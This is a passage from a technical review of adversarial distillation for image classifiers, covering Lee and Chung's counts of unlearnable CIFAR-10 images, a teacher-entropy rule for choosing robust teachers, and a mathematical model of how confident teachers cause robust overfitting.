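| WRN-34-10 | 46 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

The unlearnable set makes up 18% of the training images for MobileNetV2, 10% for ResNet-18 and 3% for WRN-34-10. It also shrinks on CIFAR-100, from 14,727 images for MobileNetV2 to 6,867 for ResNet-18 and 1,652 for WRN-28-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, all 30 networks of a ResNet-18 variant failed on the same 25,391 of 100,000 images.

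These counts let us define the capacity gap as the set of images that the larger architecture can classify under attack and the smaller one can't. At least 3,658 of the images that every ResNet-18 gets wrong under attack are ones that some WRN-34-10 gets right. A large teacher is then a problem only if it is confident on those images, which would explain why teachers of the same size can produce such different students.

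However, the counts come from training images, which a network can get right by memorising them. Larger networks memorise more easily, so WRN-34-10 may have memorised some of the images it appears to have learned. Training the large network on part of the data and attacking it on the rest would distinguish learning from memorising. The number of images that all 60 networks get right doesn't grow with network size, and is lowest for WRN-34-10. One poor run is enough to remove an image from that group, so the counts depend on how much the runs disagree as well as on what the architecture can represent.

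To see what a ResNet-18 retains of each image, Lee and Chung also started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. In their examples, the reconstructions of learnable images have recognisable shapes, while those of unlearnable images are noise or distorted fragments. This supports their view that the network has no useful representation of unlearnable images, although a figure with a few examples can't show how general the difference is.

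### Hard images or wrong labels

Some of the unlearnable images may be mislabelled. *Soften to Defend* (2024) shows mislabelled CIFAR-10 training images, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and argues that fitting them worsens robust overfitting. Lee and Chung reject bad data as the explanation because larger networks have fewer unlearnable images. That argument isn't conclusive, since a larger network can also memorise more wrong labels. Relabelling the 5,217 images by hand would show how many have the wrong label.

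Independent evidence that hard images cause overfitting predates the work on teachers. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over a whole training run. They then trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest images, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random ones, with equal numbers from each class. Robust test accuracy fell late in training with the random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, adversarial training failed and overfitted even more. When they trained on the full dataset, the loss on the hardest images fell fastest late in training, while robust test error was rising.

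Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking hardly depends on the architecture. This fits Lee and Chung's counts if roughly the same images are hard for networks of all sizes and larger networks can learn more of them. Difficulty would then be continuous, with no sharp boundary between the unlearnable set and the 22,884 images in between. Liu and colleagues saw that some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so both explanations probably apply to some extent.

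*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) suggests that the harm may instead come from images with a small loss, on which the attack has become too easy for the network. The two ideas may be compatible, because a hard image has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Tracking when the loss on the unlearnable set becomes small during training would help to tell them apart.

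### What the students of a good teacher give up

Lee and Chung's counts for individual training methods contain a surprising detail. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, with ten networks per method.

| Training method | Wrong in all 10 networks | Right in all 10 | Depends on the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 8,360 | 25,927 | 15,713 |
| TRADES | 10,217 | 26,903 | 12,880 |
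| ARD, LTD WRN-34-10 | 10,464 | 34,007 | 5,529 |
| ARD, WRN-70-16 (64.20%) | 8,627 | 32,714 | 8,659 |
| ARD, WRN-94-16 (73.71%) | 7,511 | 27,598 | 14,891 |
| ARD, WRN-28-10 (63.38%) | 8,047 | 26,323 | 15,630 |

The LTD network is the best teacher of the four, yet its students consistently fail on 10,464 training images, 2,104 more than networks trained without a teacher. They also consistently succeed on 34,007, which is 8,080 more. Only 5,529 images depend on the random seed, about a third as many as in ordinary adversarial training. A good teacher seems to make its students fail consistently on some images and become much more reliable on the others. With the most confident teacher, the WRN-28-10, all three counts are close to those of ordinary adversarial training, as expected if its soft labels are almost hard labels.

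Students of the LTD teacher fail on many training images that they have the capacity to classify. With ordinary adversarial training, the number of images that all ten networks get wrong falls from 13,898 for MobileNetV2 to 2,608 for WRN-34-10. With the LTD teacher, it falls only from 11,926 to 9,682. The WRN-34-10 student could classify most of those 9,682 images if it learned from hard labels, so its failures must come mainly from the teacher's labels. Even so, a student can be more robust on new images while failing on more training images.

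### Tests of the unlearnable images

To test whether the unlearnable images cause overfitting, Lee and Chung started with a training set of learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones, about twice their natural share for ResNet-18. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each mixture in three ways: ordinary adversarial training, distillation from the confident WRN-28-10, and distillation from the LTD WRN-34-10.

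As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell further late in training for students with no teacher and for those with the confident teacher. With the LTD teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even when the share reached 20%, and robust accuracy on the training images levelled off below 100%. Each replacement also removes a useful image, which alone could lower accuracy, but the LTD teacher's students lost the same images without the same decline. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Lee and Chung didn't try replacing learnable images with ones of intermediate difficulty, which would show whether the harm is specific to the unlearnable images or grows with difficulty.

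Their second test examined what a network learns from these images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) had already linked robust overfitting to networks memorising hard labels. Lee and Chung randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, left the other labels unchanged and ran ordinary adversarial training. The ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, which it could only have memorised. Its robust test accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as it did with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy was much lower.

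The correct labels of about a tenth of the training set contribute almost nothing to robustness in ordinary adversarial training. Discarding those images would not necessarily solve the problem. Liu and colleagues added training images from easiest to hardest and found that the extra images helped, but only with early stopping. Hard images can evidently be useful before the network starts to memorise them. Lee and Chung don't report the simplest remedy to try, which would be training on the full dataset with only the 5,217 unlearnable images left out.

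They did examine how memorising some images harms others. In ordinary adversarial training, 10.21% of test images were classified correctly under PGD-20 at the best epoch but incorrectly at the last, while 3.30% went from wrong to right. Without an attack, the final networks still classified more than 95% of the first group correctly, but accuracy on these images fell steeply as the perturbation budget grew, to nearly zero at 8/255. The decision boundary now passes too close to them. Lee and Chung's mathematical model predicts the same combination of good clean accuracy and lost robustness.

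The same measurements include the peak robustness of TRADES, which their earlier comparison of teachers left out. TRADES peaked at 47.6% under PGD-20 and fell to 44.0% by the last epoch. Students of the very confident WRN-70-16, which has 66.10% robust accuracy, peaked at 47.7% to 51.4% across five distillation methods. So at their best epochs, even this teacher's students were at least as robust under PGD-20 as networks trained with TRADES. AutoAttack might change the order, because TRADES usually loses less accuracy than other methods when the attack gets stronger.

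### Smaller and larger perturbation budgets

A ResNet-18 should have fewer unlearnable images when the attacker can change each pixel less. Lee and Chung confirmed this by repeating the procedure at five perturbation budgets. They also trained students from the four teachers at each budget. The last four columns give these students' robust test accuracy, with the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images in brackets.

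| Budget | Unlearnable images | LTD WRN-34-10 (1.906) | WRN-70-16 (1.582) | WRN-94-16 (0.872) | WRN-28-10 (0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18 | 81.42 | 79.89 | 79.46 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03 | 71.13 | 66.70 | 65.47 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37 | 62.12 | 55.05 | 52.34 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47 | 53.48 | 44.39 | 41.85 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11 | 44.46 | 37.27 | 35.31 |

At 2/255 almost no images are unlearnable and the four teachers' students are within 2 points of each other. At 8/255 the gap between the best and worst is 13.6 points, and from 4/255 upwards the students rank in the order of their teachers' entropy. (Lee and Chung don't name the attack, but the LTD teacher's 55.47% is too high for AutoAttack and close to their PGD-20 results.)

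Their explanation predicts this, but the budget changes more than the number of unlearnable images. A smaller budget makes the whole task easier and reduces overfitting in general, as Liu and colleagues found in networks trained without a teacher. Any cause of overfitting that confident labels make worse would therefore produce a similar table. The gap also stops growing at 10/255, although the unlearnable set is 50% larger than at 8/255. The replacement test is better evidence because it changes the images and keeps the attack the same.

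### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

If confidence on the unlearnable images is what makes a teacher harmful, an engineer could measure it before training any students. Finding the exact set takes 60 training runs, so Lee and Chung propose an approximation that needs only one:

1. Train one reference network with ordinary adversarial training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.
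2. Attack the training images with ten steps of PGD and list the ones that the reference network gets wrong.
3. Give the attacked versions of the listed images to each candidate teacher.
4. Average the entropy of the teacher's outputs, and choose the teacher with the highest average.

For a list $U$ of images and changes $\delta_S$ that the attack on the reference network finds, the score of a teacher $T$ is

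$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U} H\big(T(x+\delta_S)\big).$$

Every candidate teacher uses the same attacked images, so each additional teacher needs only one pass over them. Measuring the share of transferable images would require training a student for every teacher.

Across the 19 published teachers, the score correlates above 0.9 with the robustness of ResNet-18 students trained with ARD, while the teachers' own accuracy does not predict it. The score's correlation is above 0.9 whether the reference network comes from ordinary adversarial training or from TRADES.

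Lee and Chung then checked whether the distillation method changes the result. Their teachers were the very confident WRN-70-16, with 66.10% robust accuracy, and the LTD WRN-34-20, with 57.71%. The table gives the students' AutoAttack accuracy.

| Method | Confident teacher, entropy 0.059 (%) | Uncertain teacher, entropy 1.882 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 | 49.62 | 9.55 |
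| IAD | 40.49 | 48.66 | 8.17 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 | 49.86 | 11.46 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 | 52.08 | 11.57 |
| IGDM | 43.91 | 52.73 | 8.82 |
| Average | 40.68 | 50.59 | 9.91 |

Changing the teacher matters about twice as much as changing the method. The best method beats the worst by 5.5 points with the confident teacher and 4.1 with the uncertain one. Besides being more robust, the uncertain teacher's students have slightly higher clean accuracy with every method, averaging 85.10% compared with 84.33%. The two teachers also differ in size, training recipe and data, so the comparison shows that the rule picks the better of the two, but not that entropy makes it better.

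### Limits of the rule

High entropy alone doesn't make a good teacher. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image has an entropy of 2.30, the maximum, and would rank above every real teacher. Its student would learn to give the same answer to every image and do no better than chance. Lee and Chung avoid this problem by using entropy to rank only the teachers that are more robust than the student could become without a teacher.

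The score is also easy to inflate, because raising a teacher's temperature brings its entropy arbitrarily close to the maximum without adding any information to its outputs. The rule can compare published networks as they are, but it can't determine how much to soften one.

The rule may not need the list of unlearnable images at all. The reference network's list is much longer than the true unlearnable set. Any ResNet-18 from ordinary adversarial training gets at least 8,360 images wrong, and only 5,217 of those are in the set, so at least about 38% of the list is images that some ResNet-18 can learn. Lee and Chung don't report how well a teacher's average entropy over all 50,000 images, or over the learnable ones, predicts student robustness. A teacher that is uncertain about hard images is probably less certain about the others too. If the overall average predicts robustness equally well,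 the rule is useful but provides no evidence that the unlearnable images are special.

An even better score might subtract the teacher's entropy on learnable images from its entropy on unlearnable ones. This would favor a teacher that is uncertain only on the images the student can't learn, and a teacher that always gives every class the same probability would score zero.

The published correlation comes from one dataset, one student architecture and one distillation method. No other group appears to have repeated the counts or tested the rule on new teachers, although Lee and Chung have released their code. Work by Liu and colleagues independently supports the link between hard images and overfitting, but it involves no teachers.

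### Raising the temperature of a confident teacher

If the teacher's confidence is the problem, softening its labels may be an easy remedy, but no published experiment appears to have tested this in adversarial distillation with one of the very robust, very confident teachers. Related experiments suggest that the result would depend on how the temperature is applied and on what information the teacher's small probabilities contain.

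Ordinary distillation divides the logits of both networks by the same temperature. This changes how much each class counts in the loss, but the loss is still lowest when the student's logits match the teacher's. A student that matches them is as confident as the teacher once the temperature returns to 1. Suppose the teacher gives cat a probability of 0.991, which a temperature of 2 softens to 0.78. If both networks use that temperature during training, the student still learns to give 0.991 in use, but if only the teacher's labels are softened, it learns to give 0.78. Chen and Lee trained the LTD networks the second way, which would make the student less confident.

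Goldblum and colleagues use the first version, with a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10. In distillation on clean images alone, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 increased a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under PGD-20 from 35.44% to 38.55%, and temperatures up to 100 gave about the same accuracy. They found ARD less sensitive to temperature. The high temperature did not make up for a teacher's lack of robustness. With an ordinary WRN-34-10 as the teacher, an ARD student reached 42.51% robust accuracy, over 4 points less than adversarial training without a teacher.

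An overtrained teacher may still have useful information in its logits. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), students again learned from clean images only. Their robust accuracy fell from nearly 40% with a teacher from epoch 20 to 0% with the same teacher at epoch 200. Matching the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities transferred more robustness, 25 points more with the teacher from epoch 100. The paper suggests that this works much like raising the temperature. If so, softening a confident teacher's outputs could recover a good deal of that information, at least when the student's training uses only clean images.

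The evidence from ordinary distillation is less encouraging for CIFAR-10. *ADS-C* (2026), which studies how to stop outsiders from copying a classifier through its outputs, softened the outputs that the copying network learns from. A temperature of 4 improved the copy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, but made it 1.0 point worse on CIFAR-10, and a temperature of 12 made the CIFAR-10 copy 6.5 points worse. The paper argues that softening helps only if the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes contain usable information, whatever the number of classes, and that on CIFAR-10 they contain too little. However, these experiments did not involve adversarial attacks. Soft labels can reduce robust overfitting even when they contain no information about the particular image, so a robust student might benefit where an ordinary one doesn't.

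Other methods already use temperature to soften labels during adversarial training. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that temperature can bring a robust network's probabilities closer to the true label distribution of attacked images, and proposes training on the adjusted probabilities. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), the teacher is a running average of the network's own parameters. Its temperature starts high, when its predictions are poor, and falls as they improve. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* adjusts the temperatures of two teachers so that neither dominates the student's training. None of these methods starts from a single, fully trained teacher that is overconfident.

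A higher temperature also softens every label, including those of images the student could learn well. Lee and Chung's explanation implies that only the labels of the unlearnable images need softening. An experimenter could test this by training two students with the 73.71% teacher, softening its labels for one student on the images that the reference network failed on, and for the other on an equal number of learnable images. If the first student became much more robust than the second, the unlearnable images would be the main reason this teacher fails. If both improved equally, the gain would come from lowering the teacher's overall confidence, regardless of which images had softened labels.

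## A mathematical model of how a robust teacher does harm

The experiments link unlearnable images to overfitting, but they don't explain how confident labels on those images could weaken a student on all the others. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proposes a mechanism and proves that it operates in a simplified setting. A student with no usable evidence about an image can match a confident teacher only by memorising the image's noise, and an attacker can then use that noise against other images.

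### The images, the student and the two teachers

The model has two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An image consists of $P$ patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch, in a random position, contains a signal, and the others contain random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. The signal patch is $\alpha y u$ in a learnable image and $\alpha y v$ in an unlearnable one, where the features $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. Both features are robust because the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\alpha$, so an attacker can weaken the signal but can't reverse it. But the budget is larger than $\sigma_n$, so an attacker can overwhelm the noise.

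The student is a two-layer network with $m$ filters $w_r$ and a cubic activation function. Its output simplifies to

$$f(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3,$$

and the sign of the output is the predicted class. Lee and Chung represent the student's limited capacity by fixing $\langle w_r, v\rangle = 0$ for every filter throughout training. The signal patch of an unlearnable image therefore adds nothing to the student's output, which depends on the noise patches alone.

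Both teachers are robust, and neither uses the noise. On every learnable image, both give an output of at least $\Gamma$, a large number, in the direction of the correct class. The "good" teacher uses only $u$. Its output on unlearnable images is 0, so it gives each class a probability of 50%. The "bad" teacher also uses $v$, so it is correct and very confident on unlearnable images too. It is called "bad" only because of its effect on this student, since it is the better classifier.

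### The two theorems

Lee and Chung prove one theorem about ordinary adversarial training and one about distillation. In every case the student learns the feature $u$, meaning that $\max_r \langle w_r,u\rangle \ge \tilde\Omega(1/\alpha)$. The cases differ in how strongly the student responds to the noise patches in its training images and in its robust test error, the probability that some change within the budget makes it misclassify a new learnable image.

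| Training | Unlearnable images | Largest response to a training noise patch | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | at most $\tilde O(\sigma_0\sigma_n\sqrt d)$ | $o(1)$ |
| Adversarial training | a few | at least $\tilde\Omega(1)$ | at least $\tfrac12 - o(1)$ |
| Distillation, good teacher | a few | at most $\tilde O(\sigma_0\sigma_n\sqrt d)$ | $o(1)$ |
| Distillation, bad teacher | a few | at least $\tilde\Omega(1)$ | at least $\tfrac12 - o(1)$ |

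Here $\sigma_0$ is the size of the student's initial random weights, $\tilde O$ and $\tilde\Omega$ are upper and lower bounds that leave out constants and logarithms, and $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The good teacher's student never responds to noise more than it did before training, and it resists nearly all attacks. The bad teacher's student memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable image and does no better than guessing under attack, as does a student with no teacher.

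### From a confident label to a weak student

The difference between the teachers comes from the gradient of the distillation loss. For an image with a positive label, let $z$ be the student's output on the attacked image and $t$ the teacher's output. The loss is the cross-entropy between their probabilities, and its gradient in $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\sigma(z)-\sigma(t),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

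A negative gradient means that training raises the student's output. On an unlearnable image, the student starts with an output close to 0.

| Teacher's output $t$ | Teacher's probability for the true class | Gradient at $z=0$ | Student output at which the gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.231 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.381 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.49995 | 10 |
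| Hard label | 1 | −0.5 | none |

A teacher output of 10 is practically a hard label, while an output of 0 leaves the student unchanged. Lee and Chung prove that the gradients from the bad teacher and the hard label differ by at most $e^{-\Gamma}$, so training with either follows nearly the same path.

The student learns $u$ first, after about $1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, because every learnable image contains this feature and moves the filters in the same direction. The gradients on learnable images then shrink. Once the student's output on such an image reaches 5, the gradient from a hard label is −0.0067. On an unlearnable image, the output is still near 0 and the gradient is −0.5, about 75 times as large.

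The student can reduce this remaining loss only through the noise patches. If $a$ is a filter's response to a noise patch $x$, in the direction of the correct label, each step raises it by about

$$\frac{3\eta}{N}\cdot\frac12\,\|x\|^2 a^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. Because the increase depends on $a^2$, growth is slow at first and then sudden. Suppose the response starts at 0.01 and grows at a rate of $a^2$ per unit of time. It takes 50 units to reach 0.02 and 90 to reach 0.1, but only nine more to reach 1. Memorisation takes about $N/(\eta\sigma_0(\sigma_n\sqrt d)^3)$ steps in total, which is longer than learning $u$ by a factor of roughly $N\big(\alpha/(\sigma_n\sqrt d)\big)^3$. The factor $N$ appears because each noise patch belongs to a single image, whereas nearly all the images share $u$.

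With the good teacher, the gradient on an unlearnable image is $\sigma(z)-0.5$, which is almost zero from the start and pulls the output back if it drifts upwards. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps, but the limit is well past the point where the bad teacher's student memorises noise. The limit may come from the proof, which adds up the sizes of all the updates as if none cancelled.

At test time, the attacker takes the memorised noise patch, scales it to fit the budget, reverses its sign according to the class of the test image, and adds it to every patch except the signal. Suppose the student's response to the memorised patch is 1 and the budget allows three times that patch. Because the activation is cubic, each altered patch shifts the output by 27 in the wrong direction. Without an attack, the memorised pattern does little harm because the noise in a new image is nearly perpendicular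 to it. With $d=100$, the typical response is about 0.1, which contributes 0.001 to the output. This fits the observation that overfitted students still classify clean images well.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) independently supports this last step. Its experiments used networks trained on data in which some images had randomly assigned labels. As the share of random labels grew, error under PGD rose sharply, while error on clean test images rose much more slowly. Stopping training early avoided much of the vulnerability. These experiments involved no teachers, but they show that memorised noise can severely reduce robustness while leaving clean accuracy largely intact.

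Real teachers fall between the two extremes, and the theorems don't cover them. The table of gradients suggests that a teacher with an output of 1 would make the student memorise more slowly and stop at an output of 1 instead of 10. An attacker can do more damage with a memorised patch when the patch produces a larger output, so a partly confident teacher should do some harm, but less than a fully confident one. This is consistent with how teacher entropy ranks the published teachers.

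### The assumptions

Lee and Chung assume that the student can't represent $v$ instead of deriving this from the student's size. The theorems therefore show what happens if a student can't represent a feature, but not that small networks have this limitation or that adding filters would remove it. The only evidence for those two claims comes from the counts of unlearnable images in networks of different sizes. The limitation is also all or nothing in the model, whereas real networks learn a large group of images in some training runs but not in others.

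The restriction on training attacks is harder to justify. During training, the attacker can change only the signal patch, but at test time it can change every patch. Lee and Chung call this an idealised setting and argue that if the student fails even here, the teacher's labels must be the cause. But the restriction could itself make failure more likely. If training attacks reached the noise patches, they would exploit the memorised pattern, and training would then tend to weaken the student's response to it.

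The restriction also affects what "overfitting" means in the theorem. The student's robust training error goes to zero under the restricted attack, while its test error stays high under the unrestricted one. The test attack doesn't depend on the image being new, so the same noise pattern would apparently also defeat the student on learnable training images. Real overfitted students, by contrast, withstand full PGD attacks on most of their training images and fail on new ones.

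The proof also needs $d$ to be larger than about $N^2$, but on CIFAR-10 $d$ is 3,072 and $N^2$ is 2.5 billion. The number of unlearnable images must be at most a fraction of $\ln d$. For CIFAR-10 $\ln d$ is about 8, while ResNet-18 has thousands of unlearnable images. Finally, the teacher's margin $\Gamma$ must exceed a large multiple of $d$, which would put its probability of error on CIFAR-10 below $e^{-3072}$. No published teacher comes close to that, though the gradients above suggest that an output of 10 would have nearly the same effect for much of training.

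The model predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. In the theorem, a few unlearnable images are enough to reduce the student to guessing, but on CIFAR-10 the effect is gradual. With a budget of 2/255, ResNet-18 still has 38 unlearnable images, yet confident teachers do almost no harm. The model is consistent with this if a budget that small no longer exceeds the noise, but then the theorem doesn't apply to that experiment.

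Robust test error in the theorems also covers only learnable images. Lee and Chung leave out unlearnable test images because the student has no information about their labels and fails on them whichever teacher it has. This makes teachers easier to compare, but "error close to zero" describes only part of a real test set. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, ResNet-18 networks from ordinary adversarial training misclassified 52.1% of test images under PGD-20 at both the best and the last epoch.

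The model's prediction of when overfitting begins also doesn't match practice. In the model, the number of steps before memorisation is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate tenfold should delay overfitting tenfold. But in real training, robust overfitting tends to begin just after such a cut. The model uses gradient descent on all the images at once, whereas real training uses small batches. The random variation between batches, which a high learning rate amplifies, may prevent memorisation early in training.

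### The simulation

Lee and Chung also trained the two-layer student on synthetic images from the model, using 200 images of four patches with $d=100$. The signal strength was 5, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the budget was 0.5. The student had 80 filters, with weights kept perpendicular to $v$, and trained for 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. For these values, the formulas above imply that the student learns $u$ roughly 390 times as fast as it memorises noise, ignoring constants and logarithms. The teachers' margin $\Gamma$ was 10.

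As the share of unlearnable images rose, both ordinary adversarial training and training with the bad teacher reached 100% robust accuracy on training images, but their robust accuracy on new images collapsed. With the good teacher, robust test accuracy stayed high at every share. The results appear only as plots. Each test used a 20-step PGD attack on only 100 new images, so a single accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

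The simulation is useful mainly because it lies far outside the conditions of the proof, which would require $d$ to exceed about 40,000 and the teachers' margin to exceed a large multiple of 100. The effect evidently doesn't depend on such extreme values. But the simulation still constrains the student's weights, so it doesn't test the assumption that matters most for the capacity gap.

### Teachers no larger than the student

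In the model, the bad teacher can represent a feature that the student can't. This difference can't explain why a teacher with the same architecture as its student would be bad, but such cases exist. A published ResNet-18 teacher produced ResNet-18 students far less robust than itself, and an overfitted ResNet-18 checkpoint was a poor teacher for another ResNet-18.

The theorem needs a student that can't learn the feature, but it doesn't need a more capable teacher. For the bad teacher, the proof uses only the size and direction of the teacher's outputs on the training images, so a teacher that had memorised the unlearnable images would give the same labels and cause the same harm as one that understood them. This is a plausible explanation of the harm done by the overfitted checkpoint.

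Nor does the student's blindness have to come from a lack of capacity. Suppose the student is free to use $v$, but only $n$ of its training images contain it. By the model's own growth rates, the student learns $v$ before it memorises noise only if

$$n\,\alpha^3 > (\sigma_n\sqrt d)^3,$$

again ignoring constants and logarithms. If a noise patch is three times as long as the signal patch, $n$ must exceed 27. A student that sees the feature less often will start memorising first, even though it could represent the feature perfectly well. This could apply to the published ResNet-18 teacher, whose extra synthetic images may contain features that are too rare in its students' training set.

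Lee and Chung's theorems don't cover this case, but their simulation could test it with a small change. Removing the constraint on the student's weights and varying $n$ would show whether rarity alone makes a confident teacher harmful.

### Why robustness may need larger networks

Two other lines of theory support the idea that small networks are at a disadvantage, though neither involves the teacher's confidence. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. They prove that a function with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit takes about $nd$.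 With only $n$ parameters, the function must be about $\sqrt d$ times as steep.

In the proof, the chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, because in high dimensions a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to fit. The probability bound assumes isoperimetry, a property of the data that makes smooth functions concentrate in this way. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that a more general bound exists without that assumption, but it is weaker for moderately smooth functions in high dimensions.

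Bubeck and Sellke also show that training a large network and then distilling it into a small one improves the small network's trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. The law thus limits how much any teacher can help a small student that has to fit noisy labels closely, but it doesn't imply that students get worse as their teachers grow. It also doesn't apply to a student that leaves some examples unfitted, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping as a possible way to avoid it. In Lee and Chung's model, an uncertain teacher has much the same effect without early stopping.

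It is unclear whether the law rules out a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, because $d$ should be the effective dimension of the images, which is much smaller than the number of pixels. One published estimate for ImageNet is about 40. With that value, the law would require 2 million parameters for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 has 11 million. Bubeck and Sellke's rough calculation for ImageNet implies a dimension of about 1,000 or more, which would raise the requirement for CIFAR-10 to at least 50 million. They describe such comparisons as highly speculative. The distillation experiments also differ from the theorem's setting. They involve classification instead of regression, measure changes to an image by the largest change to any pixel value instead of Euclidean distance, and test robustness on new images instead of the fit to training data.

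*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies robustness on new images in two-class problems where images of different classes are always further apart than the attacker can move them. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists. A network with about $Nd$ parameters can classify all $N$ training images robustly. To classify new images robustly, it may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $d$, even if a straight boundary separates the two classes. If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension $k$, that number grows exponentially with $k$ instead.

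This fits the pattern of high robust accuracy on training images and much lower accuracy on test images. But the exponential requirement applies to the worst case, and Li and colleagues don't show that photographs are such a case. The result also covers teachers, since even a network with 366 million parameters is far smaller than an exponential requirement would demand. And it can't explain why one teacher's student is 10 points more robust than another's when both students have the same architecture.

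### Soft labels as estimates of class probabilities

Aditya Menon and colleagues developed a different theory, for ordinary distillation, in which the ideal soft label gives the true probability of each class for an image. Some images are ambiguous, so these probabilities can be split between classes. Suppose 70% of pictures like a given one are cats and 30% are dogs, and a student predicts exactly these probabilities. With hard labels, its loss is 0.36 when the label is "cat" and 1.20 when it is "dog", an average of 0.61. With the true probabilities as the label, the loss is always 0.61. Removing the random variation leaves the average loss unchanged, but the student's training depends less on which labels the dataset happens to contain.

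Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the teacher has to estimate them. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) concludes that the best teacher is the one with probabilities closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate classifier. Suppose two teachers give the cat picture probabilities of 0.999 and 0.65 for "cat", when the true probability is 0.7. They are equally accurate on it, but the first is off by 0.299 and the second by 0.05. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) bounds the student's error in terms of the teacher's mean squared error, and the first teacher's squared error on this picture is about 36 times the second's.

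This could explain why AutoAttack accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a teacher, since it depends only on which class the teacher ranks first. However, *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't explain why minimising a less variable loss should make the student more accurate. The theory also assumes that images keep their class probabilities, which may not be true under attack.

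*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to a mismatch between attacked images and their labels. An attack may change an image's true class probabilities, but adversarial training keeps the original label, so the mismatch acts like label noise, as if some labels in the dataset were wrong. A confident teacher would reproduce the mismatch, while softer labels could reduce it. The paper also suggests that larger networks may be more robust partly because they are less sensitive to this noise, which would link capacity to overfitting without any unlearnable features. The size of the mismatch on ordinary photographs is uncertain, because a change of 8/255 rarely alters what a person sees.

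The two accounts also differ on what happens after overfitting begins. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent, in which test performance worsens and later improves. In Lee and Chung's model, the memorised response never shrinks, so the student doesn't recover. Training the student of a confident teacher for several times the usual 200 epochs would show which account is more accurate.

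They also differ on which teacher is best. In Lee and Chung's model, the signal $v$ completely determines the class of an unlearnable image, so the true probability of the correct class is 1 and the bad teacher's confident label is almost perfect. The good teacher's 50% is wrong by that standard, yet it produces the robust student. The theories agree only if "true probability" means the probability given the features the student can use. Without $v$, an unlearnable image is equally likely to belong to either class, so 50% is the right label.

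On this reading, the best teacher depends on the student. If only true class probabilities mattered, the same teachers should be best for students of every size. If the images a student cannot learn also matter, a confident teacher should do less harm to a WRN-34-10 than to a ResNet-18, because the larger student has fewer such images. Distilling the 63.38% and LTD teachers into both students, with the same data and training schedule, would test this directly.

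## Teachers and students of different architectures

A teacher can differ from its student in architecture as well as size. Nearly all the image classifiers compared so far are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into square patches, and every layer combines information from all of them. ViT-B/16 is the "base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A convolutional student might have trouble copying a transformer even with as many parameters.

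### Weak points and internal features

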